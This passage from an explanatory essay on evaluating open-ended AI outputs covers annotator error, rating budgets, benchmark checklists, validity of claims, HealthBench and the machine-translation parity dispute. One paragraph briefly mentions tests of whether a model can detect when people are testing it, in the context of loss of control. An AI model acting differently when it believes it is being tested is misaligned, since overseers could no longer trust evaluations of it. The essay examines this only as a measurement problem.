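| 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

If this team can collect 1,200 ratings, it would do better to recruit nine more annotators than to have the same three rate 300 more findings.

If the same three annotators also rate System H, their leniency adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the difference. The error from the findings doesn't cancel, because each system reports its own findings. With 100 findings per system, the difference has an error of √2 × 0.04 = 0.057. Some of this error would cancel if the items were tasks that both systems attempted, since a hard task tends to lower both scores.

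Rating more findings doesn't average out an annotator's preference for one system. An annotator who likes long explanations will favour System G on finding after finding if G writes longer ones. If the size of G's lead varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.05, using three annotators adds a standard error of 0.05/√3 ≈ 0.029 to the comparison, however many findings they rate.

Leniency matters again if different people rate the two systems, which can easily happen when a team adds a new model to an old leaderboard and the original annotators are no longer available. With three annotators for each system, leniency adds an error of √2 × 0.058 = 0.082 to the difference. The new annotators should then rate a sample of the old outputs too, so the team can see how much stricter or more lenient they are.

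Whether to include the annotators' error depends on whose opinion the score is meant to represent. If it represents maintainers in general, the three annotators are a sample and the total error of 0.07 is appropriate. If the shop has only three maintainers and all of them rated the findings, there is nobody else to generalise to, and the error is 0.04.

Three people also give only a rough estimate of how much annotators differ. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, the one calculated from three people could easily be from 0.02 to 0.19. A team with more annotators can estimate both errors together by resampling. It draws findings at random with replacement, draws annotators in the same way, recalculates the score, and repeats this a thousand times. The spread of the results is the total error. With only three annotators, the estimate of their part of the error is still rough, and this method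 also makes it about 18% too small.

### How many people should rate each item

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. Its simulations were based on existing human labels, such as ratings of whether a comment is toxic. One simulated system answered just as people did, while the other's answers were partly random. The paper then tested which combinations of items and raters could reliably tell the two systems apart.

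For each dataset, at least one scoring method needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the smallest sufficient number of ratings almost always involved more than ten people per item, far more than the usual three to five. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that even the few public test sets with several ratings per item have too few.

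The best way to divide ratings between items and people depends on the score. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of the research, explains that extra items help more if the score measures how often a system matches the majority vote, while extra people help more if it measures how well the system reproduces the full range of opinions. With 1,000 ratings, a team might have five people rate each of 200 findings in the first case and 20 people rate each of 50 in the second.

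The case for more human raters is somewhat weaker than these results suggest. In the simulation, each system gave as many answers per item as there were human raters, so adding raters also added data about the systems. A benchmark that scores a single report from each system wouldn't get this benefit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also cites Dorner and Hardt's result that, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two systems, a team with a large enough budget does better to label new items than to relabel the same ones.

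The first simulation also treated ratings of different items as if they came from unrelated people, so it ignored how lenient each person is across items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real annotators along with their rating habits. In one of their datasets, 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the researchers kept track of who had rated what, and 0.019 when they didn't. In a dataset of toxic comments, which groups of people had rated in batches of 20, taking the groups into account raised the number of ratings needed for the accuracy metric from 500 to 2,500.

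The number of ratings needed also rises quickly as systems become more similar. For one score on the chatbot data, it rose from 1,000 to 2,500 when the share of random answers from the worse system fell from 30% to 20%. So 1,000 ratings is not a safe rule for comparing similar systems. But the study appears to have drawn separate raters for each system, so differences in leniency between raters didn't cancel out as they would if the same people had rated both. A team that uses the same annotators throughout may need fewer ratings than these results suggest.

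Pandita and colleagues also note that public benchmarks often omit the codes that link an annotator's ratings across items. Without them, nobody can repeat this analysis.

A small pilot is probably a better guide than any general number. If five people rate the same 20 findings, the team can estimate how much ratings vary between findings and between annotators, put both standard deviations into the formulas above, and see which error is larger. The studies above concern ratings of existing items. When annotators write their own lists, there is another reason to recruit an extra person, who will also add findings that the others missed.

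### What published checklists ask for

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist with eight headings, including defining what the benchmark measures, preparing for models that have seen the test, and using statistics to compare systems. They suggest that benchmark authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) developed 46 criteria, partly from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers, and scored 24 benchmarks on each from 0 to 15. The average score for reporting statistical significance was 5.6, and 14 of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any estimate of uncertainty. That is a better record than in the larger review, perhaps because most of the 24 were well known and repeated runs also counted.

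*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) presents DataRubrics, which covers datasets in general and has ten dimensions. Whoever fills it in must support many of the answers with a reason and the location of the evidence in the paper.

| | Bean and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues | Winata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Demographics, and steps to reduce bias | Involvement of domain experts | Human or model, expert or not, one or several |
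| Data collection | Sampling of tasks, and checks on their quality | How the authors built the benchmark and why | Instructions, rubrics and examples, each recorded separately |
| Quality of scoring | Measures that reflect variation in subjective labels | Validated automatic scoring | Who checked the data, and how |
| Uncertainty | Estimates for all main scores | Significance or uncertainty of results | No separate dimension |
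| Use of the score | Limitations and design trade-offs | How to interpret the score and how not to | The dataset's role in training or evaluation |

DataRubrics is the most useful of the three for describing annotators, and Bean and colleagues are the clearest about subjective labels. Neither recommends reporting what share of the valid answers the references contain. BetterBench recommends reporting limitations, where authors could mention coverage but don't have to. All three are better suited to benchmarks whose authors know the right answers than to benchmarks with incomplete reference lists.

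Error bars also cover different sources of uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues recommend running the same model several times, for example with different random seeds. This measures variation in the model's own output, a third source of error alongside items and annotators. A score with an error bar of 0.02 from repeated runs can still have an error of 0.07 from the other two sources, so benchmark authors should state which sources their error bars include.

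Readers often can't work out details that a paper leaves out. Winata and colleagues had experts use DataRubrics to describe 100 conference papers, and a second expert checked each description. When the team re-examined 100 of the answers, 26% were still wrong, often because the experts had mistaken human annotation for a model's work. The exact share is uncertain because this re-examination relied partly on GPT-4.1 mini, but the result suggests that many papers don't make clear whether a person did the labeling.

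A completed checklist doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. Reuel and colleagues weight every criterion equally and concede that developers could raise their score by meeting the easy ones. The statement "Experts annotated the data" would be an acceptable entry on most forms but would give readers little information.

In January 2026, NIST's announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST report uses statistical models to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. It tests this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks with fixed answers, including GPQA-Diamond. Authors could apply the same kind of statistical model to open-ended benchmarks by adding a term for annotators.

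In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network recommends checking LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample, keeping the judges' logs, reporting uncertainty, and recording every change to a rubric. This advice is sound for people who run existing benchmarks, but it excludes building benchmarks and interpreting their results, the two stages where incomplete and subjective references cause the most trouble. A team could follow all of it and still check its judge against a majority vote that hides a split between maintainers and controllers.

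### Two limitations paragraphs

Many papers mention incomplete and subjective references in a limitations section. Here is how such a paragraph might read for the refund benchmark:

> Our reference findings may be incomplete, and judgments of value are subjective. We addressed this by recruiting experienced annotators, who reached reasonable agreement. Readers should still interpret the results with caution. We plan to expand the benchmark.

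Every sentence could be true, but the paragraph is empty. It would fit almost any benchmark in this field, and a reader who skipped it would use the scores in the same way. An informative version could be:

> Two maintainers separately read the same 200 logs in October 2026 and listed what a maintainer should fix. Each stopped after 20 hours because the budget ran out. They listed 12 and 10 findings, with four in common, so our combined list of 18 probably covers 60% or less of what maintainers would accept. No controller took part, and we expect the list to miss some findings about wrong refunds. We leave findings that don't match the list out of the score, but both maintainers accepted 31 of a random sample of 50 such findings. Three maintainers then rated 100 findings from each system. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.78 for truth and 0.31 for value. Average value scores have a standard error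 of 0.07, mostly because annotators differ in leniency. This does not affect comparisons between systems, because the same three people rated every system. We publish all individual ratings.

The second paragraph takes about a minute to read and can change what several readers do. A controller learns that the benchmark is a poor guide to which system will catch double refunds. A developer whose system produced many unmatched findings learns that most of them may be valid. Another team could recruit a controller to fill the gap the authors expect, then use the published ratings to check whether the new annotators are stricter than the original ones.

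The second version has more numbers, and they help readers interpret the score. "Our annotators had an average of 7.3 years of experience" is precise, but doesn't help anyone decide whether a missing finding counts against a system. To check whether a detail is useful, benchmark authors can imagine a different value and ask whether readers would then treat the score differently. If the two maintainers had shared nine findings instead of four, the estimated coverage would be close to 100%, and readers would have much more reason to doubt an unmatched finding.

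The informative version can still mislead. The 60% is rough because it comes from only four shared findings. Maintainers who wrote the references may be too quick or too slow to accept findings they had missed. Authors can also disclose minor weaknesses at length and omit the serious one. But other people can check specific statements, unlike a phrase such as "reasonable agreement".

### The cost, and a version for small teams

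Following these recommendations may take too much annotator time. If reading a log takes three minutes, one annotator needs ten hours for the 200 refund logs, and ten annotators need a hundred hours in total. Collecting 1,000 ratings is realistic for short comments that take a few seconds each. The graders in *GDPval* needed more than an hour per comparison, so 1,000 comparisons would have taken them over 1,000 hours.

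The objection holds for the number of annotators, but most of the other items on the list take little work. Benchmark authors already know who wrote the references, for whom, under what instructions and why collection stopped, and they can write this down in an afternoon. They also have the individual ratings and can resample them with a few lines of code. Where confidence intervals would take too many resources, Bean and colleagues ask authors to discuss the trade-off instead.

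A small team could do the following:

1. Write one page with the seven facts about the references, and put "unknown" where nobody knows.
2. Have a second person read 40 of the 200 logs separately and list their own findings. At three minutes per log, this takes two hours.
3. Have two people separately judge 50 unmatched findings, drawn at random from all the systems. At five minutes per finding, this takes them about eight hours between them.
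4. Have the same people rate every system, without knowing which system produced which output.
5. Publish the individual labels with a code for each annotator.

The second and third steps add about ten hours of work. They give the team a rough estimate of coverage, a first measure of agreement, and the share of unmatched findings that people accept, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The coverage estimate will be very uncertain if the two lists share only two or three findings from the 40 logs. Two annotators are also too few to estimate how much annotators in general differ in leniency, so the team should state that its error bars don't include this variation.

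A model doesn't replace a person as the second annotator, though it would be cheaper still. In the astronomy study, the models agreed with each other much more than with either human rater, so a second model might well have made the labels look more reliable than they were. If a team can't find a second person, it is still worth publishing that one maintainer wrote all the references and nobody checked them.

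A benchmark that reports 60% coverage can look worse than one whose coverage was never estimated. Reviewers can reduce this penalty for disclosure by asking every team for the figure and treating a missing one as unknown, not as 100%.

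## Which claims a score can support

Suppose System A matches 12 of the 18 reference findings about the refund agent and System B matches 9. The team then announces that A understands agent failures better than B. That claim could be false even if every match is correct, because the team counted only matches to 18 findings about one agent.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, takes this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick. For example, A's 12 matches are good evidence that it reports what two maintainers noticed, but weak evidence that its report would help a controller stop wrong refunds.

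Denny Borsboom's definition is stricter. A test is valid for a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The chapter follows Borsboom on what validity is and Messick on how to establish it. The requirement that the property exist is hard to meet for open-ended outputs. If maintainers and controllers value different findings, there may be no single property called "insight" that A has more of.

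Collecting more data can't correct a wrong interpretation of a score. The chapter gives the example of a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs, but whose tasks come from a tutorial website that the top-scoring models saw in training. With more tasks from that website, the benchmark would only measure memorisation more precisely.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels of measurement, illustrated here with the refund agent: a loose concept ("what matters"), a precise version of it ("problems that cost the shop money or refund the wrong customer"), the measuring instrument (the reference list with its matching rules), and the individual measurements (the verdict on each finding). They say that machine learning researchers often skip the precise version. A team that skips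 it can't judge whether its reference list is a good instrument, because nobody has written down what the list should measure.

### Five claims, from weaker to stronger

Each of these claims about Systems A and B needs a premise that the previous one doesn't.

| Claim | Added premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A matches these references more often than B | The matches are correct and the lead isn't luck | People recheck a sample of matches, and the team runs both systems several times |
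| Annotators like these prefer A | The annotators resemble the wider group, and their choices reflect what that group wants | New people from the group compare whole reports without knowing which system wrote them |
| A finds more of what matters | Someone has defined what matters and for whom, and the references cover both systems' important findings about equally well | Annotators judge the importance of matched and unmatched findings |
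| A's output helps its users | Users read the report, believe it, can act on it and wouldn't have managed as well without it | The team randomly gives users A's report, B's report or none, then measures results |
| A is as good as an expert | Experts did the same job under fair conditions, and the grading captures what makes them good at it | Graders assess experts' work in the same way, and any shortfall is too small to matter |

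System A could match more references than system B and still lose a vote among the people who wrote them, perhaps because its report is badly organised. The claim that those people prefer A therefore needs its own evidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 US physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 clinical questions, two at a time and without knowing which system wrote which. The questions came from users of OpenEvidence, one of the four systems, so the results may not apply to what other physicians ask. The median submission took 127 seconds, which is enough time to read two answers but rarely to check their sources, so the physicians may have preferred some answers because they looked accurate.

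The third claim can be false because a match count gives every finding the same weight. If finding the double refunds is worth ten points and any other finding is worth one, and only B found the double refunds, then A's 12 matches are worth 12 points and B's 9 matches are worth 18.

For the fourth claim, people often substitute users' impressions. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of a clinical assistant, asked physicians how much time they felt it saved them. Their answers are closer to usefulness than a benchmark score is, but people can misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them.

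The claims are ordered roughly by how many assumptions a team needs to support each one from a match count alone. The order isn't strictly logical. A report can be as good as an expert's but go unread and so help nobody. A team can also establish the fourth claim without the third, as Manglik and colleagues did when they measured how much engineers improved an agent with each report.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends that authors state which level they are claiming and why the evidence doesn't yet support a stronger claim. An example is "A matched more of our references than B. We don't know which report readers would prefer, because we haven't asked any."

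### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench, the medical chat benchmark mentioned earlier, with 262 physicians from 60 countries. They wrote rubrics for its conversations, most of which a language model had generated, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the score is

points earned / total of all positive points,

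limited to the range from 0 to 1.

When a score adds up rubric points, good features can make up for a serious omission. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms, 5 for explaining possible causes and 4 for plain language. An answer that does everything except advise an ambulance scores 15/25 = 0.60. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, instead gives no credit to answers that cover too few criteria, using a threshold that physicians calibrated.

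In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on HealthBench, up from 0.32 for GPT-4o the year before. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that o3 and GPT-4.1 also scored higher than answers written by physicians. With physicians treated as one of the competing systems, this supports the first of the five claims, that the models' answers met more of the criteria. The fifth claim, that the models outperform doctors, also requires that writing such answers be a fair test of a doctor.

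OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinical experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. Length matters because most criteria reward content that an answer includes. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, about 70% of the criteria were of this kind, with a median of 12 criteria per answer. A short answer may therefore miss half the criteria even when it is exactly what a patient needs.

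GPT-4.1 does the grading, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check and got an average F1 score across "met" and "not met" of 0.707, compared with OpenAI's 0.709. But the check covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share. About 85% of the criteria used to grade the AI Overviews were each written for a single conversation, so the check is only indirect evidence that GPT-4.1 applies them as physicians would.

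In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which addresses several of these problems. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 525 cases as clinicians' professional queries, scored with an adjustment for length. The physicians who wrote the comparison answers worked in the relevant specialty and had web access and unlimited time, as Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) explain. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100:

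| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians' written answers | 43.7 |

This is much better evidence than the 2025 comparison. It supports the claim that the best system answers difficult written queries from clinicians better than specialists do, as judged by these rubrics. The choice of cases probably makes the result more impressive, because it should lower models' scores more than physicians'. About a third of the cases came from physicians who were trying to make models fail, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have. The score of 59.0 therefore doesn't describe performance on typical queries.

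OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, so agreement from another method is useful. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses. The panel rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than those written by physicians, and found fewer failures, such as overlooked warning signs, in the model's responses. This supports the second claim, about what annotators prefer, although OpenAI ran both studies.

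Neither study tracked patients' health, which is much harder than hiring physicians to write answers. OpenAI therefore has evidence for a narrow form of the fifth claim, about written answers, but not for the fourth, that the answers improve anyone's health.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated news as well as professionals. Bilingual crowd workers saw one translated sentence at a time with its source and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations on a test set. They said that parity didn't mean freedom from errors and might not extend to other languages or subjects.

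A study with few ratings can miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference does not establish equality. Suppose people truly prefer the human translation to the machine translation in 55% of comparisons. A study with 50 comparisons would find no significant difference about nine times in ten, while one with 2,000 would almost always find one. To support a claim of equality, researchers should state in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

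Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience to compare the same translations. The translators saw either single sentences or whole articles and chose the version that better expressed the meaning of the Chinese text.

| | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
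| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference between the human and machine translations was significant only for whole documents. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Nobody could notice this inconsistency from a single sentence.

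Only four translators gave the 200 document ratings, but the significance test treated the ratings as independent. The test therefore overstates how certain the results are for professional translators in general.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, found further problems. Two professional translators ranked the human translation clearly ahead of Microsoft's, while three language-processing researchers saw no significant difference. Half of the Chinese texts in the original test set had been translated from English, and translated texts tend to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. The human translations contained significantly fewer errors than Microsoft's.

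Hassan and colleagues' ratings could still be accurate. Crowd workers who saw single sentences didn't favour the human translation, while professionals who read whole articles did. Each result is about what particular annotators prefer under particular conditions. The mistake was to treat the first result as showing that the machine was as good as an expert.

WMT, the main yearly evaluation of machine translation, has since responded to much of this criticism. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation with professional annotators, longer documents and deliberately difficult texts.

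Machine translation has also improved. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT campaigns in which annotators marked errors in both the human reference translation and the machine output. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. For English to Spanish, it came eighth of 15. On the 2024 texts, the best systems were better than the translations WMT had commissioned, though a different translator might have done better.

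The same data show why the ranking is more informative than the error rate. Annotators marked at least one error in 86% of segments in a reference that ranked first in 2022, but in only 19% of segments in the English–Spanish reference that ranked eighth. Kim and colleagues warn that absolute scores aren't comparable across years because annotators, guidelines and subjects differ.

In September 2026, people still outperformed models at translating texts chosen to be hard. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 examples that at least eight of ten translation models had failed. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", which leading models translated into Czech with a word for female nurses. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on a selection of the examples, passing about 42%. Almost all the human translations of these examples passed, but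 contributors could submit an example only if their own translation passed.

Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked 22 other people to rate a sample. The human translations scored 81 out of 100 and Gemini's scored 77. When the raters also saw the rules describing what each example was meant to test, the scores were 91 and 68. With the rules, the raters may have noticed errors they had missed, or come to care about things they had considered minor.

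Whether machine translation has reached human level depends on the texts, the people it is compared with, and what counts as the translator's job. The 19 professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) worried that these systems intrude on human parts of the work, including verification, which a score for the finished text doesn't measure.

### When a decision needs an absolute finding

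A serious objection to reporting only relative findings is that some decisions depend on absolute performance. A hospital deciding whether to use a model can't rely on a ranking, because the best of ten systems may still be dangerous. Similarly, if the shop wants the refund agent to work unsupervised, it needs to know how often the agent pays the wrong person. Knowing that another agent does so more often doesn't help much.

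Some absolute questions don't need a reference list. The shop can count double refunds in its payment records, even if its annotators missed them. Such outcomes are the best evidence, but they are available only after someone has used the system, so the shop could start with small refunds that a person can reverse. If a random sample of 300 refunds contains no wrong payment, the true rate is probably below 1%, with the usual 95% confidence. At 50,000 refunds a month, that could still mean up to 500 wrong payments.

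This approach doesn't work for harm that nobody can reverse or observe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests of properties such as situational awareness, which is roughly a model's ability to identify what it is and detect when people are testing it. There is no established standard to check these tests against, and waiting for a loss of control to see whether they were accurate would defeat their purpose.

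The team can also observe what users do, such as how many customers write again within a week or how often a clinician deletes a suggested sentence. Users' actions are better evidence than their ratings of whether they rely on an output, but they may rely on one that is wrong. A customer wrongly denied a refund may give up, leaving the same record as a satisfied customer.

OpenAI reports from monitoring its own traffic that the rate of health responses flagged for possible factual errors fell by 71% in two months. This is a relative change and doesn't include the rate itself. Falls from 7% to 2% and from 0.07% to 0.02% are both about 71%, but they are very different for users.

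The Decoder also reports an absolute figure for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. Doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations before launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, so about one in 250 failed. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how serious the failures were, which could range from an outdated citation to a fatal dose. Doctors may also have missed some errors.

A human baseline can make an absolute score easier to interpret. A score of 59 means more if readers know that specialists' work scored 44 when graded with the same rubric. Gaps in the rubric affect both scores, though not always equally, as the difference in answer length showed. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance on HealthBench drops by about a third in the worst case. Experts may also be the wrong comparison, since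 many people would otherwise use a search engine or ask nobody.

Decision-makers don't always need an exact figure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold and suggests asking whether every credible interpretation of the evidence would justify the same action. If the refund agent's error rate is 0.2% by one group's labels and 0.9% by another's, a shop has to settle the dispute if it can tolerate only 0.5%, but not if it can tolerate 2%.

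### Claims that survive missing references

An incomplete list can still support *one-sided claims*, which state a minimum or a maximum. If A matches 12 references, and the references and matches are correct, A found at least 12 valid problems. Adding references can only raise that number. For the same reason,

true precision ≥ measured precision.

In the earlier example with 40 valid findings, "at least 32% of the findings are valid" was correct but not very informative, because 80% were valid. Measured recall is not a lower bound in this way, because adding references to the list can raise or lower it. To keep subjectivity out of the claim, the team can count only the references that every group of readers accepts.

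The team can also say that A missed at least six known problems. This kind of claim is often more useful for safety decisions. One confirmed double refund shows that the agent can refund a customer twice, even if the list of its other faults is incomplete, but the agent could pass any number of tests and still have faults. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that developers can also learn to pass a safety benchmark while leaving other risks in place.

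*Last Translation Benchmark* is built to support claims about specific known errors, which its rules test for. Zouhar and colleagues say that it isn't meant to estimate the quality a typical user experiences. The best model's pass rate of 42% means that it still fails in many known ways, not that 58% of ordinary translations are bad. LLM judges also agree more when asked about one specific error. Kendall's tau between the rankings by different LLMs averaged 0.87 when they checked the rules and 0.72 when they gave general quality scores.

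A missed finding doesn't prove that a model couldn't have found the problem. If A's report doesn't mention the double refunds, that shows only that A didn't report them in that run, with those instructions. A may have detected them and left them out to keep the report short, or it might find them on a second attempt. In Zouhar and colleagues' results, models passed an average of 7% of the examples when given only the text and 90% when also given the rules. Some rules nearly state the answer, but the models could clearly produce most of the translations when told what to look for.

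A report that mentions no dangerous problem is also only limited evidence that there isn't one. If one agent in ten has a dangerous fault, and the system finds 70% of such faults with no false alarms, a report of no faults lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3%. But if the 70% was measured on a list of obvious faults, and the system finds only 30% of dangerous faults in general, the chance falls only to about 7%.

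### When "it is subjective" is no objection

People can also use the limits of human judgment to dismiss a sound result. In the Läubli, Sennrich and Volk study, agreement between translators was low, with a kappa between 0.13 and 0.32. Someone who wanted to keep believing in human parity could have cited this low agreement and said that translation quality is just a matter of taste.

But annotators can disagree about single items and still support a clear overall comparison, as AnalysisBank's novelty labels showed. Suppose many translators each prefer the human version for 60% of the articles, and their choices are otherwise random. Any two of them agree 52% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Yet if 200 of them each judge one article, a 60% to 40% split would be very unlikely without a real preference. Kappa misses the shared preference that the comparison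 is meant to detect because it subtracts the agreement that preference produces.

Critics make a stronger objection to a score when they name a change that would reverse the result. *GAPS* (2025), a competing medical benchmark, argues that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the weights affect the result. A critic could weight every criterion equally, or use weights from another group of physicians, and see whether the models still outscore the physicians they were compared with. If they do, the choice of weights doesn't explain the models' lead.

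Many disputed outputs also contain objective errors. Translators may disagree about which version of an article reads better, but translating "WeChat" as "Twitter" is wrong. Similarly, the refund team may never agree on how much a report should say about running costs, but if A's developers call the missed double refunds subjective, someone can count them in the payment records.
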